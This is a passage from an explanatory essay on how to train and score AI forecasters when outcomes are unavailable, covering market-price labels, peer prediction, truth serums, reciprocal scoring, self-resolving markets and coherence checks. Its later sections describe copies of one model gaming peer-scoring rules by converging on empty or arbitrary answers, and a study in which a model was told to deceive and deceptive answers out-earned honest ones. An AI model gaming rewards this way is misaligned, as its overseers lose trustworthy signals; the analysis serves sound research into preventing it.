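Where no market exists, the model's own later forecast can serve as the label. For example, the model forecasts in December and again in February, after two more months of news, and training moves the December answer towards the February one. This resembles temporal-difference learning, in which a program learns from the differences between its successive predictions. Lee and colleagues argue that the February forecast is a useful label because it reflects what happened in between. The method could even work for questions with no exact rule for settling them, such as whether ChatGPT has been good for English education.

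The danger is that the model is graded against its own answers. A model that answers 50% in both December and February is perfectly consistent and learns nothing. The method also doesn't correct a mistake that affects both forecasts equally, such as a wrong assumption about how fast ice sheets melt. To keep the later answers accurate, the training must also use outcomes or outside forecasts.

### Experiments with both kinds of label

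Levy tested the argument about noise on school arithmetic, where the right answer is known. The problems all had answers between 25 and 75, and Levy treated each answer as a probability. One copy of a small model learned from the answer itself. Another learned from a simulated outcome, so that an answer of 40 became 100 with a 40% chance and 0 otherwise. Levy rewarded a third only for formatting its answer correctly. After 512 problems, the first copy was right about 75% of the time and the third about 67.5%. The copy that learned from simulated outcomes averaged about 65% over several runs, so the noisy rewards were no better than rewards that carried no information about the answers.

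The results on real questions were similar. The models Levy trained on outcomes ended up answering 50% to every question. Training on market prices cut the logarithmic loss of a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 1.66 to 0.42, which was lower than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.62. However, Levy calculated this loss using market prices instead of outcomes, so the improvement shows that the small model learned to agree with the market, but not whether it got better at predicting events.

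The comparison also put outcome-based training at a disadvantage. The training algorithm divided rewards by their standard deviation, which pushes forecasts towards 0 and 100% when the label depends on luck but does little harm when the label is a price. In a note added in October 2026, Levy accepts that this weakens the outcome-based results. The real outcomes also came from other platforms, and the models trained on them had to find their evidence in old versions of Wikipedia articles. Other groups, as described earlier, have trained successfully on outcomes. Levy's experiments do support the narrower claim that a few hundred outcomes are too few to train a small model.

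*Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha et al., 2026) provides stronger evidence because it checks forecasts against what happened. Its model predicts whether announced company takeovers will go through. The target company's share price implies a probability of a good outcome for shareholders. If a bidder offers $50 a share, and the shares now trade at $46 but would fall to $30 without the deal, that probability is (46 − 30)/(50 − 30), or 80%.

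Jajal and colleagues made each label by blending the deal's outcome with the probability that the market implied seven days after the forecast date. The market's weight was 0.3 when the companies announced the deal and fell to zero as the deal neared its end. Suppose the implied probability that a newly announced deal will fail is 10%. The label for failure is then 0.73 if the deal fails and 0.03 if it doesn't, instead of 1 and 0.

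On 404 later deals, the model trained on these blended labels had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.181 for a version trained without the market's part. All of the difference was in calibration, where the error was 0.039 with the blend and 0.081 without it. Including the market's part seems to have improved only the model's confidence levels, since the version without it was, if anything, slightly better at telling risky deals from safe ones.

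### Can a pupil beat the crowd that taught it?

One objection to proxy labels is that a model rewarded for matching the market price can at best reproduce that price, which anyone can look up. Lee and colleagues partly agree. They think a model trained only on prices would have difficulty beating the market, and they recommend using prices alongside outcomes.

The objection is right about errors that all the prices share, but random errors average out. In the example with a hidden probability of 0.3, a single price has an average squared error of 0.0089, of which 0.0025 comes from the shared error and 0.0064 from random error. A model that has learned from 100 such prices has an error of 0.0025 + 0.0064/100, or about 0.0026. It would be more accurate than the market, provided that it could recognise similar questions and knew as much about each one as the traders. The second condition is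 hard to meet. Levy's models had only a few paragraphs of news to go on, and all three sizes performed about equally well, which suggests that they lacked information rather than ability.

A model trained on outcomes as well as market forecasts can become more accurate than the market. The takeover model scored 0.151 (lower is better), while the market's implied probabilities scored 0.229, or 0.199 after recalibration. The recalibrated figure is the fairer comparison because the scoring gave failed and successful deals equal weight, although only about one deal in seven fails. That weighting favours forecasts that overstate the risk of failure, which a well-calibrated price doesn't do. The model's forecasts had a correlation of only 0.36 with the market's, so it had not simply learned to copy them. The correlation was 0.75 for a conventional statistical model that took the market's probability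 as an input.

A model trained on crowd forecasts can be useful without beating the crowd. Halawi and colleagues' system scored 0.179 and the human crowd 0.149 (lower is better), but an average of the two that gave the crowd four times the system's weight scored 0.146. Jajal and colleagues report a similar result for *AIA Forecaster* (2025). The system did worse than prediction markets on its own, but combining its forecasts with the markets' gave better results than the markets alone. Markets also cover only a small fraction of the questions people care about. No market covers the city's tide gauge, for example, so a model that could answer as well as a good market would be valuable there.

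### Scoring questions that are still open

Developers who test forecasters face the same shortage of outcomes. Half of the 500 questions in each ForecastBench round come from prediction platforms, and *AIA Forecaster* notes that some of these questions have resolution dates as late as December 2050. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) used two rounds from the autumn of 2025. By 10 April 2026, only about 100 of the 250 platform questions in each round had resolved.

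The benchmark paper *ForecastBench* (2024) provisionally scores a forecast on an unresolved question by its squared difference from the platform's crowd forecast from the previous day. Once the question resolves, the outcome replaces the crowd forecast. The paper justifies this on the grounds that crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches.

A provisional score of this kind can rank forecasters in the wrong order. Suppose the crowd stays at 30% when the true chance is 20%. While the question is open, a forecaster who copies the crowd gets a perfect score of 0, and one who correctly answers 20% gets 0.01. When the question resolves, the copier's expected score is 0.17, which is worse than the other forecaster's 0.16.

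The benchmark's main leaderboard now appears to count these questions only after they resolve. According to Dominus, the superforecasters' market score in August 2026 was based on 57 resolved questions out of the original 90. The leaderboard still uses the crowd's forecasts to adjust for difficulty, by subtracting the market's Brier score on each question. This doesn't reward copying the crowd, because the same amount is subtracted for everyone who answers the question.

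Models that can see the market price copy it even without being trained to match it. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger found in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompts, and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. Training a model to match prices would reinforce this copying, so a developer has to keep the price out of the evidence. Levy later found that 8 of 1,024 news summaries contained the current price or something close to it.

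### Thin markets, shared errors and crowds of machines

Many markets have few participants, and some are on questions that interest few people besides their creators. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* points out that users of play-money sites such as Manifold can ask about anything, including their own lives. In Halawi and colleagues' test set, the crowd's Brier score was 0.200 on Manifold, 0.127 on Polymarket and 0.104 on Metaculus, although the sites' questions also differ in difficulty. Halawi and colleagues dropped questions with little trading or few forecasts.

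Random scatter in thin markets matters less than shared bias. If the standard deviation in the earlier example rises from 0.08 to 0.20, outcomes become better labels than prices at 69 similar questions instead of 82. If the standard deviation stays at 0.08 and the shared bias doubles from 0.05 to 0.10, this happens at 21. A developer should therefore worry more about consistent bias in a busy market than about random errors in a thin one.

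Long-range markets are likely to have such a bias. Suppose an event almost certainly won't happen by 2036, but the market charges 10 cents for a share that pays a dollar if it does. A trader could bet against it by paying 90 cents now for a dollar in ten years, a return of about 1.1% a year. Unless the market pays interest on the stake, a savings account may well pay more, so few traders will bother to correct the price. Jajal and colleagues adjust for interest when they work out probabilities from share prices, but the deals they study usually take months. A developer can also correct the bias on short-range questions by comparing old prices with outcomes, but nobody will have the outcomes of questions about 2060 for decades.

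Expert panels don't tie up money, but the developer has to choose the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines forecasts that 169 superforecasters and subject specialists made in 2022. On the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, the two groups were about equally accurate overall. If their forecasts for the end of the century differ, this record gives a developer no reason to prefer one group's answers as labels. Panelists also need a reason to answer honestly when their answers will never be checked against an outcome, and some payment schemes try to provide one.

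Future crowds may consist largely of AI systems. Metaculus had 173 bots forecasting on 297 questions in its spring 2026 tournament. They were competing in a contest set up for bots, so the number doesn't show how much AI contributes to ordinary crowd forecasts or market prices. If that contribution becomes large, the effect on the labels will depend on how similar the systems' mistakes are. For k forecasters whose errors have standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with one another, the error of their average has variance

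σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If 100 forecasters each make errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.02 when their errors are independent and 0.14 when the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5. With that correlation, adding a thousand more forecasters would barely reduce it. Models that read the same news or learned from the same text could easily have errors that correlated, and some models follow the market closely. Of 531 sets of forecasts that Dominus examined, 77 had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price.

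In the extreme case, an oracle would train on prices set by earlier versions of itself and learn their mistakes as if they were the crowd's opinion. AI forecasts can also improve a crowd's forecast, as they did in Halawi and colleagues' average, when they add information that the other members lack. A developer who wants purely human labels could recruit a panel, but would struggle to stop its members from asking a chatbot.

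## Scoring forecasters against one another when no answer will come

An oceanographer who gets a flat fee for forecasting the sea level in 2060 earns the same whether she works on it for a week or guesses in a minute. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that looks for rules under which self-interested people do what the rule-maker wants, suggests instead paying forecasters according to how their answers compare with other people's. With the right formula, each forecaster does best by being honest as long as the others are honest too, even if nobody ever learns the truth. For an oracle, the training signal would take the place of the payment.

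People who are rewarded only for matching one another have a reason to leave out what they think the others don't know. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2025), a review of more than 25 such mechanisms, gives the example of two players who earn a reward if they put the same label on a picture. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

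### Peer prediction and its empty answers

In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed turning each person's report into a forecast of another person's. In Lehmann's worked example, a journal asks reviewers whether to publish a paper. Everyone knows that 20% of papers are good, and that a reviewer likes 40% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. If one reviewer likes a paper, it is equally likely to be good or bad, so a second reviewer has a 25% chance of liking it. If the first reviewer dislikes it, the chance is 14%. The editor can do this arithmetic for the reviewers, treating a vote to publish as a forecast of 25% and a vote to reject as a forecast of 14%, and then score each forecast against another reviewer's vote.

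With the Brier score, a reviewer who likes the paper expects a loss of 0.188 for voting to publish and 0.199 for voting to reject, so the honest vote is the better one. This follows from a theorem that honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no reviewer gains by being dishonest if all the others are honest. The theorem assumes that all reviewers start from the same beliefs, that the editor knows those beliefs, that everyone draws the same conclusion from the same evidence, and that different evidence leads to different forecasts.

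But rejecting every paper unread is also an equilibrium. If all reviewers do this, each vote counts as a 14% forecast of something that never happens, and the loss is only 0.02, compared with an average of 0.13 for honest reviewers. Once more than about 21% of reviewers reject automatically, even a reviewer who has read the paper and likes it does better to reject it too.

Later schemes remove the reward for constant answers by comparing reports over many questions. Suppose two judges each answer yes or no to the same 20 questions. Both say yes to eight, both say no to eight, and they disagree on the other four, twice in each direction. One scheme bases the reward on the determinant of this two-by-two table of counts, which is 8 × 8 − 2 × 2 = 60. A judge who always says yes leaves one row of the table empty, which makes the determinant zero. But if both judges swap every yes and no, the determinant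 is still 60, and no scheme of this kind can distinguish this swap from honest answers.

### The Bayesian truth serum

The journal editor has to know what reviewers believed before they read the paper. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, gets around this by asking each person for an answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. Someone who gives answer k scores

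ln(x̄ₖ/ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ/x̄ⱼ).

Here x̄ⱼ is the share of people who gave answer j, yⱼ is this person's prediction of that share, ȳⱼ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, and α is a positive weight. The first part of the score rewards a person for giving an answer that is more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions of the shares.

Honest answers tend to be surprisingly common because people treat their own view as evidence of what others think. Suppose a large panel considers whether the sea at the city's tide gauge will rise 30 centimetres by 2060. Beforehand, everyone thinks it equally likely that the evidence will persuade 60% of the panel or only 20%. A persuaded member then gives the first possibility a 75% probability and expects half the panel to say yes. An unpersuaded member expects a third to say yes. The average prediction is therefore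 below half, so persuaded members expect "yes" to be more common than predicted. The table gives the expected value of the first part of the score, assuming everyone else is honest.

| Member's real view | Answers yes | Answers no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| No | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Prelec's theorem still assumes common starting beliefs, although the organiser doesn't need to know them. It also assumes that the panel is very large and that people who hold the same view have the same expectations about everyone else. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, everyone scores zero, so agreeing on an empty answer is less attractive than it is in the journal.

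The serum works with a list of possible answers, so anyone using it for a probability or a quantity has to divide the values into ranges, which can produce odd results. Lehmann describes a study of long-range energy prices by Zhou and colleagues (2019). Experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11% to 25%, or by 51% or more, would have earned high scores, but those who expected a rise of 26% to 50% would have earned a negative score. Lehmann takes this as a sign that the theorem's assumptions did not hold.

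### Reciprocal scoring

Reciprocal scoring is much easier for forecasters to understand. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes splitting people with strong track records into two independent teams and paying each person more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) recommends the method for long-range scenarios. If all the forecasters expect the others to aim for accuracy, the accurate answer is what Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* calls a stable Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking to one another.

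Rewarding forecasters for matching one another may create more than one equilibrium. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their numbers match. All three could write 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and each of these is an equilibrium. To exclude the low-effort ones, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody does, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone expects serious work to lead to the same number. The last assumption is strong for questions about 2060, because careful researchers may well disagree on them.

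A forecaster who finds information the other team has missed also has a reason to ignore it. To counter this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of the 50 members of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%.

In their first experiment, 1,284 people recruited online worked through ten forecasting tasks. One group earned money for matching the real outcomes, another for predicting the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third had no incentive to be accurate. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. Lehmann points out that this wasn't quite reciprocal scoring, because the participants were predicting a better-informed panel, which they could reasonably treat as a stand-in for the truth. Two equal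 teams predicting each other would have no such guide.

The second experiment did use two teams of superforecasters, who predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect Covid deaths. The forecasters estimated what would happen if the government adopted each policy immediately. Otherwise they might have predicted more deaths under a mask mandate simply because governments impose mandates when deaths are high. The teams' medians were fairly similar, but there are no outcomes to check them against.

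Two related methods score forecasts against a stand-in for the truth instead of against the other team. Proper proxy scoring rules, which Witkowski and colleagues introduced in 2017, use a combination of everyone's forecasts, such as the mean. This encourages honesty in people who trust the mean more than themselves, but it also rewards copying the crowd, as ForecastBench's provisional scores do.

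Surrogate scoring rules, developed by Liu, Wang and Chen, score a forecast against a stand-in for the true answer and correct for the stand-in's errors. Suppose the stand-in is a yes or no derived from other people's reports, and it is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the truth. Let L₁ be the Brier loss that the forecast would receive if the event happened and L₀ the loss if it did not. The rule gives the forecast a loss of (0.8L₁ − 0.2L₀)/0.6 when the stand-in is yes and (0.8L₀ − 0.2L₁)/0.6 when it is no. If the event happens, the stand-in is yes 80% of the time and no 20% of the time, so the average loss is exactly L₁. The error rate is hard to find because the organiser has to infer it from how much people's reports agree across many questions, and people who share a mistake also agree.

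### A market that settles itself

The organiser of any of these schemes still has to combine the answers into one forecast. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that does this as it goes along. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and add their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last k forecasters receive a flat fee, and all the others receive

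r ln(q/q′) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q)/(1 − q′)),

where q is the forecaster's own probability, q′ is the one before it and r is the final one. This is the amount by which the forecaster reduced the cross-entropy, a measure of mismatch, between the market's forecast and the final forecast. Someone who moves the forecast from 40% to 60% gains 0.20 if the market closes at 75% and loses 0.16 if it closes at 30%.

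The final forecaster can stand in for the truth because that person has seen everybody's contribution. The flat fee is there to stop manipulation. Two confident forecasts that agree earn more than two hesitant ones, so a forecaster near the end could profit by exaggerating and pulling the final forecast along. When at least k further forecasters bring evidence of their own, that influence fades. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that the gap between a forecaster's real belief and the final forecast that the forecaster should expect is at most

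¼ × ((1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)) × (1 − δ)ᵏ,

where η is the lowest probability that any piece of evidence has under either outcome, and δ measures how well the evidence tells the outcomes apart. If each forecaster has a clue that points the right way 70% of the time, k = 45 guarantees a gap below one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

Under the theorem's assumptions, honesty is an equilibrium if k is large enough. Forecasters must reason perfectly, be indifferent to risk, start from common beliefs and know all this about one another. Different clues must lead to different forecasts, no clue can be too weak or too strong, and the clues must be independent of one another given the outcome. If everyone repeats the opening forecast, nobody earns anything. Using the final forecaster as the benchmark also matters, because forecasters scored against the person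 an even number of places later could alternate between 0 and 100% and earn unlimited amounts.

### Experiments with people

Lehmann does not recommend using any of these mechanisms yet, because the evidence is thin and most participants can't follow the rules. Gao and colleagues (2014) had online workers play a simple version of peer prediction many times, and the workers soon coordinated on dishonest reports that paid more. Workers on flat pay were more honest. The setting favoured flat pay, though, because honesty took no effort and the players could see what each combination of reports would earn.

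Most tests of the truth serum don't really test the formula, because researchers tell participants that honesty will earn them the most and leave out the details. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec (2013), people who were giving away real money donated 44% of it. People answering hypothetically said they would give 77% if they had received no assurance about honesty, and 47% if they had. This is a poor guide to training an oracle, which responds to rewards and not to assurances about them. In a more relevant experiment by Weaver and Prelec, participants received no assurance and only saw their scores, and they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on.

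Baillon, Peker and van der Zee (2025) tested peer betting, in which people bet on one another's answers, and explained the payments to participants in full. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to see a marble drawn from it. Those betting on their peers did more of this work than those on flat pay, and their guesses were more accurate as a result. They did less of it than those betting on the truth.

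Srinivasan and colleagues had not tested their self-settling market when they published it. The evidence on such markets comes from simpler designs that pay the closing price. Ahlstrom-Vij (2020) found one as accurate as an ordinary market at estimating the share of black balls in an urn, but few participants passed a comprehension check. In an experiment with 78 people, Slamka and colleagues (2012) found these simpler markets slightly worse than an ordinary market and no better than chance on yes/no questions.

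### When the forecasters are copies of one model

Complicated rules are less of an obstacle for an oracle, because training reinforces whatever earns reward, even if the model couldn't explain the formula. But training also reinforces exploiting loopholes, and copies of one model are especially likely to find them.

These schemes need forecasters who know different things. Suppose the 50 opponents in reciprocal scoring are copies of one model that all run the same search. Either all of them find the article or none do, so the chance that they all miss it is 90% instead of 0.5%. In the self-settling market, later copies with the same evidence add nothing, so the final forecast is no better than the first as a stand-in for the truth.

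With copies of one model, the truth serum gives every answer the same score. Randomness in the output may lead 60% of the copies to say yes and 40% to say no, but every copy can predict this split equally well. The first part of the score is then ln(0.6/0.6) for yes and ln(0.4/0.4) for no. Both are zero, so training favours neither answer.

Copies can also settle on an uninformative answer without planning to collude. The theorems guarantee only that nobody gains by changing strategy alone, but copies with shared weights change together. If the journal's reviewers were copies, an update that made one slightly more likely to reject automatically would do the same to all of them. Past the 21% mark, each copy would earn more reward by rejecting even the papers it liked, and further training would push all of them towards rejecting everything.

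Scoring by the determinant removes the reward for constant answers, but it still rewards arbitrary conventions. Two copies that said yes to every question with an even number of words and no to the rest would agree completely. If the 20 questions split evenly, the determinant would be 10 × 10 = 100, compared with 60 for the honest judges who sometimes disagreed.

A developer can make the copies less alike by giving each one different articles to read. This gives them the kind of private information the theorems require, but it doesn't remove mistakes in the shared weights.

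### Peer scoring for language models

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses judges built from different base models instead of copies. One model answers a question, several others judge whether the answer is correct, and the determinant formula sets the judges' rewards. An algorithm then adjusts the probabilities of their verdicts without retraining the models, and the majority verdict guides the model that answers. On three sets of exam-style questions, Chen and colleagues report accuracy gains of over 10% compared with existing methods. They also prove that the judges' behaviour converges on honesty, but their analysis keeps the judges close to a reference behaviour, such as honest reporting, so it offers little protection to a system that starts far from honesty.

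*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) used peer prediction to retrain a model. A small "expert" model estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after reading a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the rise in log probability. If the estimate rises from 1% to 4%, the score is ln 4, or about 1.39.

The participants were four clones of a model with 8 billion parameters, one of them told to deceive, and the expert was a model with only 135 million parameters. Qiu and colleagues first trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer score. This restored most of the lost accuracy and worked better than having a 7-billion-parameter model grade the answers directly. However, most of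 the participants were honest from the start, and the questions came from school and professional exams rather than forecasting.

A weak expert worked better than a strong one, perhaps because, as Qiu and colleagues suggest, a weak expert can't work out the answer alone and so depends more on what it reads. In a separate test, the correlation between peer scores and correctness was 0.10 with the smallest expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. The 7-billion-parameter model did better as an ordinary judge, with a correlation of 0.24. Across groups of questions, the correlation between average peer scores and accuracy also varied by subject, from 0.80 in mathematics to 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. The last figure is discouraging because long-range forecasting needs much general knowledge.

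Qiu and colleagues also varied how many of the four participants were deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, deceptive answers earned more than honest ones once half the participants were deceptive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, honest answers still earned more at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. Their theorems cover a participant who deceives alone, and the paper leaves collusion as an open problem.

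## Rewarding answers that obey the laws of probability

Unlike peer scoring, which needs several forecasters who know different things, a coherence check needs only one forecaster and several related questions. Suppose an oracle gives a 60% chance that the sea at the city's tide gauge will rise at least 30 centimetres by 2060 and, in a separate conversation, a 60% chance that it won't. The two chances must add up to 100%, so at least one answer is wrong. A developer can see this today, without an outcome or anyone else's opinion. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* proposed tests of this kind for tasks where people can't judge the answers themselves, and used them to show that a chess engine gave opposing valuations to equivalent positions.

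### De Finetti's theorem and the sure profit

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti treated a stated probability as a price. If an oracle gives an event a probability of 0.60, anyone may buy from it, or sell to it, a ticket that costs 0.60 and pays 1 if the event happens. A Dutch book is a set of such bets that makes a profit whatever happens. A bettor can make one against the oracle above by selling it one ticket on each answer. The bettor collects 1.20, pays out 1 on whichever ticket wins, and keeps 0.20.

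By de Finetti's theorem, the probabilities stated for a finite list of events allow no Dutch book if and only if some single probability distribution over the possible outcomes gives every event its stated probability. Probabilities that meet this condition are coherent. If such a distribution exists, every bet at the stated prices has an expected profit of zero under it, so no combination of bets can make a profit in every outcome. If no such distribution exists, some combination of bets can. So, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*, if a set of answers allows no Dutch book, no further test of the same answers can show them to be incoherent.

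The size of the best Dutch book measures how incoherent the answers are. Andrews and Sarkar first divide the future into the finest outcomes that the questions distinguish. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let bᵢ be the stake on it, which is negative for a bet against. The arbitrage profit is then

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

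The inner part is the bettor's profit in the worst outcome, and the bettor chooses stakes to maximize it. Total stakes are limited because otherwise a bettor with any sure profit could double it by doubling every bet. Finding the best stakes is a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly when the table M is not too large.

In one of Andrews and Sarkar's cases, a language model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The first two probabilities should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. The bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return lands in the wide range, it also lands in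 a narrow one, so the payouts cancel. If it lands elsewhere, no ticket pays. The bettor keeps about 0.011 per unit staked either way.

The arbitrage profit also equals the smallest number d such that moving each answer by at most d makes the whole set coherent. Here, raising the first two answers by 0.011 and lowering the third by 0.011 makes them coherent. Andrews and Sarkar prove this equality by treating the bet as a game in which the bettor picks the stakes and an opponent picks a probability distribution over the outcomes. A standard theorem about such games shows that the result is the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent moves first, the bettor does best to put the whole stake on the event with the largest gap between the stated probability and the opponent's. The opponent therefore chooses the distribution that makes the largest gap as small as possible.

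None of this requires the events to happen soon. Andrews and Sarkar ran the same calculation on forecasts of stock returns ten years ahead.

### A market with moving prices, and ten checks

Paleka and colleagues limit the bettor's profit differently, by imagining a market maker who adjusts the price as the bettor trades. Moving a price from F to p earns the bettor ln(p/F) if the event happens and ln((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't. This is the same formula as in the self-settling market, with the real outcome in place of the final forecast. They measure incoherence by the largest total profit the bettor can guarantee over all the questions in a group.

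For an event with stated probability a, whose negation has stated probability b, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

If an event and its negation are both priced at 0.6, the bettor moves both prices to 0.5. The bettor loses ln(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, on one trade and gains ln(0.5/0.4), or about 0.22, on the other, for a net gain of about 0.04 whether or not the event happens.

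The two measures differ most near certainty. Suppose a forecaster gives an event and its negation probabilities of 0.50 and 0.60, or of 0.89 and 0.01. Both pairs miss a total of 1 by 0.10, so the linear program gives each an arbitrage profit of 0.05. The logarithmic version gives 0.010 for the first pair and 0.057 for the second. The larger penalty for the second pair seems sensible, because a forecaster who can't decide between 1% and 11% is far more confused than one who can't decide between 40% and 50%.

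Paleka and colleagues apply their measure to ten kinds of question group. In the table, P stands for the probability that the forecaster states.

| Check | Questions asked | What coherence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | A; A in other words | The two answers are equal |
| Consequence | A; B, which follows from A | P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| And-or | A; B; A and B; A or B | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) |
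| And | A; B; A and B | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 and 0 |
| Or | A; B; A or B | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) and 1 |
| But | A; B but not A; A or B | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | A; B given A; A and B | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
| Double conditional | A; B given A; C given A and B; all three | The product of the first three answers equals the fourth |
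| Expected evidence | A; B; A given B; A given not B | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The conditional check tests whether a conditional forecast is consistent with two ordinary ones. If an oracle gives a 25% chance that Congress will pass a carbon tax by 2030, and a 60% chance that US emissions will halve by 2040 if it does, then it must give a 15% chance to both happening. In the betting version, the bet on the conditional forecast is void if Congress doesn't pass the tax.

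The expected-evidence check compares today's forecast with the forecasts the oracle would make after learning another fact. Suppose the same oracle gives emissions a 40% chance of halving without the tax. Its overall forecast must then be 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 40%, or 45%. An overall forecast of 65% would be incoherent whatever the chance of the tax, because it is higher than both forecasts it should average.

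A forecaster can easily pass a few of these checks without knowing anything. Paleka and colleagues point out that answering 50% to every question satisfies negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. It fails the conditional check, because multiplying its 50% for A by its 50% for B given A yields 25%, but it also answers 50% for A and B together.

Separate checks can also miss an inconsistency in the set as a whole. Suppose exactly one of three candidates will win an election, and an oracle gives each a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing. The answers pass every negation check, but the chances of winning add up to 120%. The linear program, applied to all six answers, finds an arbitrage profit of 0.067. Adding questions to a set can raise this figure but never lower it, so a low arbitrage profit is weak evidence that the oracle is consistent if the developer asked only a few loosely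 related questions.

### Why the nearest coherent answers always score better

An oracle doesn't bet, so the threat of losing money to a clever bettor may seem irrelevant. Philosophers have raised the same objection about people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* notes that someone with incoherent beliefs can avoid the loss by refusing to bet. The best argument for rewarding coherence therefore concerns accuracy.

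According to a theorem in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, for every incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set with a lower total loss in every possible outcome. No such replacement exists for a coherent set. For the Brier score, the nearest coherent set is always an improvement. Take the answers of 0.6 and 0.6 for the sea-level rise and its negation, and replace them with 0.5 and 0.5:

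| Outcome | Summed Brier loss of 0.6 and 0.6 | Summed Brier loss of 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The sea rises 30 cm | 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |
| It doesn't | 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52 | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50 |

The geometric proof represents a set of n forecasts as a point f with n coordinates, and each possible outcome as a point v whose coordinates are 1 for the events that happen and 0 for the rest. The summed Brier loss is the squared distance from f to v. The coherent forecasts are the weighted averages of the outcome points, which form a solid shape with flat sides and no dents. For an event and its negation, the outcome points are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the shape is the line segment between them.

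Let g be the point of this shape nearest to f. For any outcome v,

|f − v|² = |f − g|² + |g − v|² + 2(f − g)·(g − v),

where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. The last term can't be negative. If it were, a small step from g towards v would lead closer to f. That step would stay inside the shape, because the shape contains the whole line between any two of its points, so g would not have been the nearest point after all. It follows that

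|g − v|² ≤ |f − v|² − |f − g|².

Moving to the nearest coherent forecasts therefore lowers the loss by at least the squared distance moved, whatever happens. In the example, the squared distance is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The same proof works for other continuous proper scoring rules, with a different measure of distance in place of squared distance. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) extends the result to scores that don't add up the losses on separate events.

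This guarantee holds for a question about 2060 as firmly as for one about tomorrow, but the improvement it guarantees is often small. For the stock forecasts with an arbitrage profit of 0.011, the correction lowers the summed loss on the three answers by about 0.0004.

The guarantee also covers only the total loss across the answers. If the true chance of the sea-level rise is 0.6, the oracle's first answer was right and its second was wrong. The correction changes the first answer to 0.5, which raises its expected loss from 0.24 to 0.25. The expected loss on the second answer falls by more than this, but a city that asked only the first question would have been better off with the incoherent oracle. The theorem shows that at least one of the answers is wrong, but not which one.

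### A coherent oracle can still be absurd

Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster answers 1 to every question whose answer is yes in that future and 0 to every other. The answers pass all ten checks and any others a developer could devise, and the arbitrage profit is zero. The dominance theorem doesn't correct these forecasts either, because it only replaces forecasts that some rival beats in every outcome, and these are perfect in the outcome where every stock rises by 150%.

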